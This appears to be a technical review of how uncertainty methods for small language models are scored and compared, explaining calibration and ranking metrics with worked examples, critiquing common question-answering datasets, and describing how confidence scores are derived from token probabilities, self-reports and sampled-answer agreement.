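# Question-answering benchmarks for comparing uncertainty methods in small language models

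## What does it mean for a small language model to be reliable, and how is that scored?

A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Its size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. Small language models have up to about 10 billion parameters. They run on phones, laptops and other cheap hardware, but they make more mistakes than the large models in data centres. A confidence score is a number attached to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A person or program can use it to treat doubtful answers differently from the rest.

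Uncertainty methods are procedures that produce such scores. Researchers compare them on question-answering benchmarks, which are collections of questions with reference answers. Most of these benchmarks are designed to measure how many questions a model gets right. For example, in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty methods on eight small models and 14 question sets, covering mathematics, commonsense, conversation about a text, and general knowledge.

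### Which models count as small

The limit of 10 billion parameters for a small model is a convention, and it varies between papers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) use this limit in *Second Guess*, and the models that Chuang and colleagues tested, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fall below it. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building a small model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it at roughly 20 billion. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) found papers whose "small" models range from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, from 1 to 9 billion, or up to about 30 billion.

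Most of these limits reflect a practical concern about memory. A parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so by Sood and Savelka's figures, the weights alone need 6 to 7 GB for a model with 3 billion parameters and 16.4 GB for Qwen3-8B. An iPhone 17 has 8 GB of memory in total. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which lets larger models fit. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* therefore ignores parameter counts and treats a model as small if the quantized model and its working memory fit in 8 GB.

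By that test, some models with more than 10 billion parameters count as small. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (PrismML, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model compressed from about 54 GB to 3.9 GB, small enough to run on an iPhone 17 Pro. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The 10-billion cutoff is still the useful one here, because most published comparisons of uncertainty methods on small models test models below it.

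Current small language models include Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, released in April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, and the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Mistral's Ministral 3. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, E2B and E4B run entirely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Google DeepMind lists E4B at 4.5 billion "effective" parameters but 8 billion in total, because the total includes large tables that the model uses only for quick lookups.

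On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, Google DeepMind reports 60.0% for E2B, 69.4% for E4B and 85.2% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, so E2B gets two in five questions wrong. But small models can do well on some tasks. VentureBeat reports that Qwen3.5 9B scored 83.2 on problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament. A model's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is wrong.

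A system can use a confidence score to decide whether to show its answer, abstain (in effect, reply "I don't know"), or route the question to a larger model, usually over a network. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal stress abstaining, since small models often run inside devices with no person checking the output. Chuang and colleagues stress routing, where an unreliable score lowers accuracy and also wastes money by sending questions to an expensive model unnecessarily.

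### Accuracy, calibration and ranking quality

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it doesn't involve a confidence score. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of right answers. For example, about 70% of the answers with confidence .70 should be right. Ranking quality is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones by giving the right ones higher scores, regardless of the scores' exact values.

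A confidence score can easily be well calibrated but poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and assigns every answer a confidence of .60, its calibration is perfect, but the score is useless for picking out the mistakes. Chuang and colleagues also note that well-calibrated scores need not track correctness, but their example is a model that confidently gives wrong answers. Such a model would be badly calibrated, so the constant score illustrates the point better.

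The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. With $n$ answers in total and $n_b$ in group $b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Zero is perfect. For ranking quality most researchers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. If $R$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, with $|R|$ and $|W|$ members, and $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, then

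$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance.

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is closer to how a system would use the score. One keeps only the most confident answer, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and averages the error rate over all these cuts:

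$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{number wrong among the } k \text{ most confident answers}}{k}.$$

A lower AURC is better. Some papers instead report the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC), which equals one minus AURC when averaged in the same way. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists AUARC among the standard measures. Unlike AUROC, both AURC and AUARC depend heavily on accuracy. A model that makes few mistakes gets a low AURC even if its confidence is random, so a difference in AURC between two models partly reflects how good they are at the questions.

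The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It therefore depends on both calibration and ranking.

### Ten answers, scored

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly. The right answers have confidence .95, .90, .85, .80, .70 and .60, and the wrong ones .88, .65, .50 and .30. In order of confidence:

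| Confidence | Answer | Wrong among those kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | right | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| .90 | right | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| .88 | wrong | 1 of 3 | .33 |
| .85 | right | 1 of 4 | .25 |
| .80 | right | 1 of 5 | .20 |
| .70 | right | 1 of 6 | .17 |
| .65 | wrong | 2 of 7 | .29 |
| .60 | right | 2 of 8 | .25 |
| .50 | wrong | 3 of 9 | .33 |
| .30 | wrong | 4 of 10 | .40 |

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Here there are 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The right answers at .95 and .90 rank above all four wrong ones. Those at .85, .80 and .70 rank above all but the wrong answer at .88, and the one at .60 ranks above two. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 19 pairs, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. The AURC is the average of the last column, .22. A perfect ordering of the same answers would give an AURC of .11,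 and a random one about .40.

To compute ECE, we split the answers into two groups at a confidence of .75. The upper five have an average confidence of .876 and an accuracy of .80, a gap of .076. The lower five have an average confidence of .55 and an accuracy of .40, a gap of .15. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, .113. This equals the difference between overall mean confidence (.713) and accuracy (.60) because the model is overconfident in both groups. If it were overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, the two errors would partly cancel in the overall difference but not in ECE.

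Halving every score while keeping the same groups doesn't change the order of any pair, so AUROC and AURC stay the same. The gaps become .362 and .125, and ECE rises to about .24, this time because of underconfidence. ECE alone doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

| Scores | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .60 | .113 | 0.79 | .22 | .19 |
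| Halved | .60 | .24 | 0.79 | .22 | .26 |
| .60 for every answer | .60 | 0 | 0.50 | .40 | .24 |

By ECE the constant score wins, although it cannot separate a single mistake from a single right answer.

ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. With ten groups of equal width (.90 and above, .80 up to .90, and so on), the original scores have an ECE of about .20 instead of .113, because several groups now hold only one answer, so their accuracy is either 0% or 100%. Real tests use hundreds of answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

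The two kinds of measure can conflict in practice. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the probability the model assigned to its whole answer was used as confidence, the ECE was 0.104 and the AUROC was 0.838. CoCoA, which combines this probability with agreement among repeated answers, had a better ECE (0.081) but a worse AUROC (0.786).

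The AUROC column is more trustworthy here. Neither method's raw values are on a scale from 0 to 1, so Hobelsberger and colleagues cut off the extreme values and rescaled the rest to fit. A different rescaling would have changed ECE, as halving did above, but barely affected AUROC. When a method's raw values aren't meant as probabilities, its ECE depends partly on how they were rescaled.

### Abstaining and routing with a threshold

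A system needs a threshold to act on a confidence score. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal use three measures to evaluate abstention. Precision is the share of given answers that are right. The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Composite risk counts both wrong answers and cases where the model abstained although its original answer was right.

With the ten answers above and a threshold of .75, the model answers five questions, four of them correctly. Precision is 80% and the error rate is 10%, but composite risk is 30% because it also counts the two right answers withheld, at .70 and .60. Lowering the threshold to .55 reduces precision to 75% and raises the error rate to 20%, but lowers composite risk to 20%. The better setting depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Composite risk gives a wrong answer and a withheld right answer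 equal weight.

Error rate and composite risk differ widely in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's own results. They give the model each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" among the options, and have it abstain if its answer changes. Averaged over four small models and four question sets, this halved the error rate, from 40.25% to 20.12%. Composite risk fell only to 29.44%, because the method also withheld right answers on about 9% of all questions.

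Calibration matters here if someone sets the threshold in advance, with a rule such as "answer only when at least 75% sure". After the halving, the model's highest score would be .475, so it would answer no questions under that rule. If the developer instead picks the threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers, the halved scores work exactly as well as the originals, and only ranking quality matters.

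In routing, much of the gain in accuracy comes from the larger model's ability rather than from the confidence score. If the five of the ten questions with the lowest confidence go to a model that answers all of them correctly, the number of right answers rises from six to nine. Sending five questions at random would raise it to eight on average, so only one of the three extra right answers is due to the confidence score.

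In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested a system that samples five answers from a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters and calls a larger model when the answers disagree too much. Routing raised SmolLM2-360M's accuracy by an average of 26.0 percentage points when the larger model was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but by only 3.0 points when it was the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The individual figures are very noisy, because each test set had only 20 to 50 questions, and SmolLM2-360M on its own scored 70% on one set in one run and 40% on the same set in the other. Still, the small model and the routing rule were the same in both runs, so the gain from routing does not measure how good the confidence score is. A fairer check compares methods with the same larger model and the same share of routed questions, as Chuang and colleagues do when they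 plot overall accuracy against that share.

### What stands in for true uncertainty

None of these measures compares a confidence score with the model's actual uncertainty. A dataset can store the right answers but not that uncertainty, because it differs between models and nobody can observe it directly. In the standard workaround, described by Liu and colleagues, a grader (a rule or another model) marks each answer right or wrong, and researchers check how well the confidence score predicts the mark.

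One of Mudgal's models, Gemma 3 1B, shows how this substitute differs from the original idea. It gave nearly the same answer each time it was asked a question, including the questions it got wrong, so the system had no reason to call the larger model. Its high confidence accurately described its behaviour but did not predict whether its answers were correct. The benchmarks score confidence by how well it predicts correctness, which is the right standard for a user deciding whether to rely on an answer.

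Marking a single answer right or wrong also cannot confirm that a confidence of .70 was accurate. That takes a group of answers, which is why ECE needs groups. A few tests take a different approach. Liu and colleagues mention work with AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, that checks whether measured uncertainty is higher when a question has several defensible readings. This gives an expected direction for the uncertainty but no true value to compare it with.

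## Which question sets are used, and what does each ask of the model?

Researchers who compare uncertainty methods rarely write their own questions. Chuang and colleagues took all 14 of their question sets from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, and used them without further processing. Other comparisons use many of the same sets, along with TriviaQA, SciQ and SQuAD 2.0. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using question sets that included TriviaQA and SciQ. Hobelsberger and colleagues used TriviaQA and SQuAD 2.0.

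The format, domain label and size of the first 14 sets below come from Chuang and colleagues. For the other three, the size is the number of questions the two other teams used. The figure after "multiple-choice" is the number of options per question.

| Question set | Format | Domain label | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | free-form (a number) | mathematical reasoning | 1,319 |
| AQuA | multiple-choice (5) | mathematical reasoning | 254 |
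| MultiArith | free-form (a number) | mathematical reasoning | 180 |
| SVAMP | free-form (a number) | mathematical reasoning | 300 |
| BoolQ | true/false | commonsense reasoning | 3,270 |
| CommonsenseQA | multiple-choice (5) | commonsense reasoning | 1,221 |
| HellaSwag | multiple-choice (4) | commonsense reasoning | 10,042 |
| OpenBookQA | multiple-choice (4) | commonsense reasoning | 500 |
| PIQA | multiple-choice (2) | commonsense reasoning | 1,838 |
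| Social IQa | multiple-choice (3) | commonsense reasoning | 1,954 |
| TruthfulQA | free-form | commonsense reasoning | 164 |
| WinoGrande | multiple-choice (2) | commonsense reasoning | 1,267 |
| CoQA | free-form | conversational and contextual understanding | 500 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice (4) | problem solving | 14,042 |
| TriviaQA | free-form | reading comprehension | 2,000 (Xia and colleagues); up to 1,000 (Hobelsberger and colleagues) |
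| SciQ | multiple-choice (4) | science | 1,000 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | free-form (words from a passage) | reading comprehension | 638 or 310 |

The 14 sets contain 36,851 test questions, about two-thirds of them in MMLU and HellaSwag. TruthfulQA has only 164 and MultiArith 180. If a model gets 70% of 164 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. For MMLU's 14,042 questions, it is less than 1 point. AUROC is especially noisy when a model gets nearly everything right on a small set, because there are few wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

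The size of 500 given for CoQA most likely counts conversations, each with a series of questions. CommonsenseQA has 12,247 questions in full, but the training and test sizes given for it add up to 10,962. Most of the missing questions belong to the official test portion, whose answers are private, so researchers usually test on the portion meant for tuning models, whose answers are public.

The format column lists PIQA and WinoGrande as multiple-choice, but their questions have only two options. A random guess is therefore right half the time, as in BoolQ, compared with one time in five in AQuA and CommonsenseQA.

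### Mathematics, from fourth grade to graduate admissions

GSM8K appears in all three comparisons. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues created it for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) because even the largest language models of the time often failed at multi-step problems. In a typical item (quoted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must give the total (72). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

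Contractors wrote the problems. Cobbe and colleagues gave them seed questions generated by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, which the contractors could use unchanged, adapt or ignore. Some of the questions were therefore at least partly written by a language model, though the paper describes the set as written by humans. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or dropped those where the answers disagreed.

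The model normally writes several lines of working before giving its final answer, which is a single number. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the answer directly, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The working complicates confidence scores because it makes up most of the text, but only the final number is graded, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as right.

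MultiArith is older and simpler. Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, collected 600 problems from a website of school worksheets, 100 for each of six combinations of operations, such as addition followed by subtraction. In a problem of this kind, Gwen has three shelves of mysteries and five of picture books, with nine books on each shelf, so she has (3 + 5) × 9 = 72 books.

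Roy and Roth trained their system on five of MultiArith's six combinations of operations and tested it on the sixth, to see whether it could handle a combination it had never seen. Chuang and colleagues instead split the questions into 420 for training and 180 for testing. Each combination has 100 questions, so a test set of 180 cannot be made up of whole combinations. Their comparison uses MultiArith only as a short test of two-step arithmetic.

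SVAMP grew out of a criticism of earlier sets. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, removed the question from each problem in two popular sets, leaving only the story. The best programs still solved 64% of the problems in one set and 78% in the other, evidently because they had learned to associate patterns in the stories with particular calculations.

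Patel and colleagues took 100 simple problems and rewrote each in several ways until they had 1,000. In one problem, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The original question is how many pens Jack has now. In one variant, the question is about Mary instead, and in another, Mary gives the pens to Jack. Other variants change the order of the sentences or add an irrelevant number. No problem needs more than two operations or goes beyond fourth-grade level, yet the best program they tested solved only 43.8%.

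This design means SVAMP's questions are not independent. The 300 test questions come from at most 100 original problems, so a model that misunderstands one original may fail several variants for the same reason. The margin of error is therefore wider than it would be for 300 independent questions. When Patel and colleagues divided the set for training and testing, they kept all variants of a problem in the same split. Without this precaution, a probe (a small classifier that learns from a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right) would train on near-copies of its test questions.

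AQuA is much harder. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, gathered 34,202 multiple-choice questions like those in the GMAT and GRE, two admission exams for graduate study. They then showed online workers five of these at a time and asked them to pick one and write a similar question with its own options and worked solution, which produced another 70,318. In one question, the model must find the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards, and the options are five fractions, including 1/221.

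The exam writers or the workers made up the wrong options. In some items, a model can find the answer by testing the options. One item asks which of five functions satisfies a given equation, and the worked solution tries them in turn until one works. A model can't do this with a GSM8K problem, which has no options. Some workers changed little more than the numbers in an existing question, and Cobbe and colleagues criticise AQuA because many of its problems share a template.

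Chuang and colleagues describe AQuA, MultiArith and SVAMP as "Algebraic word problems", but MultiArith and SVAMP require no algebra. Roy and Roth distinguish arithmetic problems from algebra problems, in which students have to identify variables and form equations. A result for "mathematical reasoning" may therefore come from fourth-grade subtraction problems, exam questions for graduate applicants, or an average of the two.

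### Commonsense, science and popular misconceptions

Eight of the 14 sets are labeled commonsense, and they differ even more than the mathematics sets do. CommonsenseQA fits the label best. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) wanted its questions to be easy for people to answer without looking anything up, but to depend on background knowledge that people seldom write down.

The questions in CommonsenseQA are based on ConceptNet, a public database that links everyday concepts. Each group of three questions starts with one concept, such as "river", and three others that have the same link to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which are all places one might find on a river. An online worker wrote three questions, each of which only one of the three places answers. One question asks where on a river a person could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is "waterfall", and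 "bridge" and "valley" are wrong options. The worker then added two more wrong options, "pebble" from ConceptNet and "mountain" of their own.

Talmor and colleagues chose this procedure because wrong options picked at random from ConceptNet would be too easy to rule out. "Bridge" and "valley" are also associated with "river", so a model can't easily pick out "waterfall" by word association alone. Workers were also told to avoid giveaways, such as the word "open" in a question whose answer is "door". Two other workers checked each question, which stayed in the set if at least one of them answered it correctly. People scored 88.9% on the final set, and the best model of the time scored 55.9%. Although 122 people wrote questions, ten of them wrote more than 85% of the set, so it strongly reflects the habits of a few writers.

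Each HellaSwag item gives the beginning of a short description, and the model picks the most plausible continuation. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the ones that fooled other models were kept. The remaining sets cover narrower kinds of common sense. PIQA is about how physical objects behave, Social IQa is about social situations, and WinoGrande tests whether the model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

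OpenBookQA fits the label less well because it consists largely of science questions. Talmor and colleagues distinguish such questions from their own because science questions also require specialised knowledge. OpenBookQA arguably has more in common with SciQ, a set of about 13,700 science questions that Xia and colleagues use. One SciQ question is who proposed the theory of evolution by natural selection, with Darwin, Linnaeus, Shaw and Scopes as the options. A researcher who relied on Chuang and colleagues' labels to compare results on science questions would miss OpenBookQA.

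TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions chosen because popular misconceptions often lead people to answer them wrongly. They cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. One question asks which cities get more rain than Seattle, which has a reputation for rain; Miami and New Orleans both do. Because the widely held belief is often the wrong answer, a high score is little evidence of common sense as usually understood.

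TruthfulQA also exists in two formats, so two papers can both report results on it even though their models did different tasks. Xia and colleagues use the multiple-choice version, in which the model only has to recognise the true statement about Miami and New Orleans alongside three false ones, including the claim that no city gets more rain. Chuang and colleagues use the free-form version, in which the model has to name the cities and a grader has to decide whether to accept cities that the answer key doesn't mention.

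### Questions that come with a passage

BoolQ is also in the commonsense group, but Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) call it a reading comprehension dataset. They collected Google queries that began with a word such as "did", "is" or "can" and had a Wikipedia article among the first five results. Annotators discarded unclear or ambiguous questions, looked for a passage in the article that answered the question, and marked the answer as yes or no. In one item, the question is whether a hurricane has ever hit the UK. The passage describes the Great Storm of 1987, so the answer is yes.

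The people who typed these queries didn't know the answers and weren't trying to write a test. Clark and colleagues think this is why the questions take more thought than one might expect. The passage directly confirmed or denied what the question asked in fewer than 40% of the examples they analysed, and the rest required some inference. About 62% of the answers are "yes", so a model can reach that accuracy by always answering "yes".

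Chuang and colleagues describe BoolQ as "Commonsense and factual reasoning questions" and do not mention its passages, but the task depends on whether the model sees the passage. If it does, it has to read about a hundred words and draw a conclusion, and low confidence would point to a difficult text. Otherwise it has to remember the relevant fact, and low confidence would point to a gap in its knowledge.

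CoQA is the only set labelled "conversational and contextual understanding". It too consists of questions about passages, asked one after another as in a conversation, and some are yes/no questions. Clark and colleagues describe it as closely related to BoolQ, except that CoQA's question writers could see the text. The two sets belong together by content, but BoolQ shares its domain label with PIQA and WinoGrande, which have no passages.

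TriviaQA was also designed to test reading comprehension. It has more than 650,000 combinations of a question, an answer and a supporting document. Xia and colleagues leave out the documents and ask only the questions, such as who the man behind the Chipmunks was (David Seville). A model can't work this out from the question, so the test measures memory rather than reading. Hobelsberger and colleagues likewise treat TriviaQA as general trivia that exposes gaps in a model's knowledge.

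In the original SQuAD, the model answers a question by copying a few words from a passage. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage does not answer, which the model should decline. Hobelsberger and colleagues call the set ideal for studying when a model should abstain, but they removed the unanswerable questions to fit their prompts. This left an ordinary reading test and reduced their planned samples of 1,000 and 500 questions to 638 and 310.

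The decision to remove the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 is understandable, because they are awkward to score. If a model correctly replies that the passage contains no answer, the usual rule is that its confidence should be high, but a method that measures doubt about the question may give a low score. Some prompts also ask only for a short answer and leave the model no way to decline. But SQuAD 2.0 was the only one of the 17 sets built around questions that a model should not try to answer, and removing them took away its main advantage for research on uncertainty.

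### Why researchers keep using these sets

These sets are used largely because they are convenient. They are public and come with answers, and most have a separate training portion, which probes need. In Chuang and colleagues' comparison, the training portions range from 420 questions for MultiArith to nearly 100,000 for MMLU.

Most of the questions are also short. CommonsenseQA questions average about 13 tokens and their answers 1.5. BoolQ questions average 9 tokens and their passages 108. Short questions save a lot of computing in a comparison as large as Chuang and colleagues', which has 896 combinations of method, model and question set. Some methods also require many answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues sample 20 extra answers per question, or 40,000 for their 2,000 TriviaQA questions alone.

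For most of the sets, a simple program can grade the answers by comparing a letter, a "yes" or a number with the answer key. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, for example, grades GSM8K by exact match. Free-form answers are harder to grade, and Chuang and colleagues use another model, GPT-4o mini, to judge whether they match the key.

These question sets were built to measure accuracy rather than uncertainty, often by comparing a program's score with people's. Cobbe and colleagues came closest to measuring uncertainty. They trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution to a GSM8K problem is right. This estimate is effectively a confidence score, but they used it to raise accuracy by picking the best of 100 solutions, not to flag answers that were likely to be wrong.

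Accuracy tests work best when every question has one clear answer, so the creators worked hard to fix or remove unclear questions. Cobbe and colleagues repaired or dropped problems on which workers disagreed, the BoolQ annotators rejected ambiguous questions, and Talmor and colleagues removed about 15% of their workers' questions after checking them. Some of the discarded questions would have been useful for testing uncertainty, because a careful reader has good reason to be unsure about them.

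Xia and colleagues similarly complain that existing sets measure what models can do, not how uncertain they are, and that the questions are always unambiguous. The general point holds, but "always" is too strong. Hobelsberger and colleagues mention ambiguous phrasing in BoolQ, and Clark and colleagues found a few debatable questions when they checked a sample of their own set. These sets can show whether low confidence goes with missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. They are much less useful for testing whether a model notices that a question is unclear, though real users often ask unclear questions.

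Xia and colleagues would like a new question set designed for evaluating uncertainty methods, with several types of question, difficulty ranging from simple to extreme, and a way for researchers to control how ambiguous each question is. Researchers can already get the variety and range of difficulty by combining enough existing sets. Controlling ambiguity is harder, because someone would have to write different versions of the same question and establish which answers each version allows.

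## Where does a confidence score come from, and how much does it depend on the way it is read?

A question set comes with an answer key, but the confidence scores have to come from the model. Researchers can read the probabilities of the words the model writes, ask it how sure it is, check whether several of its answers agree, or train a small program to detect its mistakes. On a phone, the choice is partly practical, because some methods run the model many times per question and others need internal values that the software may not expose.

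### Probabilities of the answer's text

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the sequence probability. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$,

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities .9, .8 and .5, its sequence probability is .36. An answer twice as long, with each of these probabilities occurring twice, gets only .13, although its tokens are no less certain. The length-normalised version removes this effect by taking the geometric mean:

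$$\bar p(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)^{1/T}=\exp\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Bigr).$$

Both answers now score .71. Perplexity is the reciprocal of this mean, here 1.41, so a lower perplexity means higher confidence.

Chuang and colleagues test perplexity, which is based on the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the ordinary average of those probabilities. The two means differ most when one token is improbable. With probabilities of .95, .95 and .05, the ordinary average is .65 and the geometric mean is .36. The geometric mean is often the better warning, since a single token, such as a digit or part of a name, can decide whether an answer is right. For multiple-choice questions they use only the probability of the chosen letter, so answer length doesn't affect the score.

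The formula Chuang and colleagues give for perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They then use its reciprocal as confidence, which would rank the least certain answers first. Perplexity does well in their results, so this is almost certainly a misprint rather than an error in the experiment.

These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes. Their main weakness is that they depend on the wording as well as the content. In *CoCoA* (2025), Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues point out that a model can give very different probabilities to two answers with the same meaning. If a model assigns a high probability to a fact but could phrase it in five ways, that probability is divided among the phrasings, and each one gets a lower confidence score.

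Sequence probabilities are also hard to use as percentages. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescale them using limits taken from the test set, so the confidence of one answer depends on the other answers. An app that handles one question at a time would need a stored sample of earlier answers to rescale scores the same way.

### Asking the model

For p(True), the model first answers the question. A second prompt then asks whether that answer is correct and allows only "True" or "False" as a reply. The confidence score is

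$$p(\text{True})=\frac{P(\text{“True”})}{P(\text{“True”})+P(\text{“False”})}.$$

This takes a second run, which is short because the model reads the question and answer but writes only one token. The software must expose token probabilities.

Stated confidence can be read from the model's text output alone. In the one-step version, the model gives an answer and a number in the same reply. In the two-step version, it answers first, then gives the number in reply to a follow-up prompt. Papers do not always use the names of confidence methods consistently. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) use "P(True)" for a number that the model writes in a second reply, which is called two-step stated confidence here.

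Small models tend to state nearly the same confidence every time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven models trained to follow instructions. Six of them stated a confidence of at least 95% in more than 87% of the replies that contained a readable number. Two never gave a low number in over 500 trials. When scores are this similar, most pairs of right and wrong answers are tied, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Replacing the number with ten categories didn't help and disrupted the models' answers. The test used one minimal prompt, so other prompts may produce more variation.

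Hobelsberger and colleagues try to spread the numbers out by sampling $M$ answers, each with its own stated confidence $C_i$. They add up the confidence behind the most common answer $\tilde a$ and divide by the total:

$$\hat C=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[a_i=\tilde a]\,C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}C_i}.$$

Suppose four of five samples give the answer 72, with stated confidence of .95, .95, .90 and .90, and the fifth gives 68 with .90. The combined score is 3.70/4.60, or .80. But if all five agree, the score is 1 at any stated confidence, even .50 for each. The formula mostly measures agreement, and the stated confidence only adjusts the weights.

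### Comparing several answers

Consistency methods compute a confidence score directly from the agreement among sampled answers. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample $m$ answers to the same question, measure how similar each pair is, and turn the similarities into a score.

The simplest similarity measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, with the sampled answers "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". The first two agree, but they share one word out of eight, so their Jaccard similarity is .125. The measure also ignores word order and handles negation badly. The alternative is an entailment model,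 a smaller model that estimates whether one statement follows from another.

From the similarities $a_{jk}$, Lin and colleagues derive a confidence for each answer and an uncertainty for the whole question:

$$C_j=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_{jk},\qquad U=1-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}C_j .$$

The "degree matrix" method gives an answer high confidence if it resembles the other samples. With Jaccard similarity, the two Olympia answers each score .375 and Corinth scores .333, which is hardly any difference. (Each answer counts as fully similar to itself, so no score can fall below one third here.) If an entailment model rates the Olympia answers as fully equivalent, they each score .667 and Corinth still scores .333.

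Chuang and colleagues use this method with five samples and Jaccard similarity. But their printed formula for confidence is $U$, which rises when the samples disagree. If they also computed confidence this way, the method's reported AUROC would be one minus the true value, such as 0.30 instead of 0.70.

Semantic entropy first sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and then measures how evenly the total is spread:

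$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\ln p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{y\in c}P(y\mid x).$$

If the three answers about Zeus were equally probable, the groups would have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy would be 0.64. It would be 0 if all three agreed and 1.10 if all three differed. This method solves the problem of wording, but it needs token probabilities as well as samples. A cruder version counts the groups and needs only text.

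Semantic entropy, like $U$, gives one value per question, so the answers "Olympia" and "Corinth" get the same score. Lin and colleagues found that scores specific to an answer are generally better at predicting whether that answer is right.

All these methods require a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues normally use 20 samples, so comparing every pair in both directions takes 380 runs of the entailment model. They found that three samples helped considerably in a test on TriviaQA with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On GSM8K, however, even three extra samples require the model to generate three more full solutions. Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest requesting several outputs in one call. In their tests of stated confidence, this changed AUROC by only about 0.03 on average compared with separate runs.

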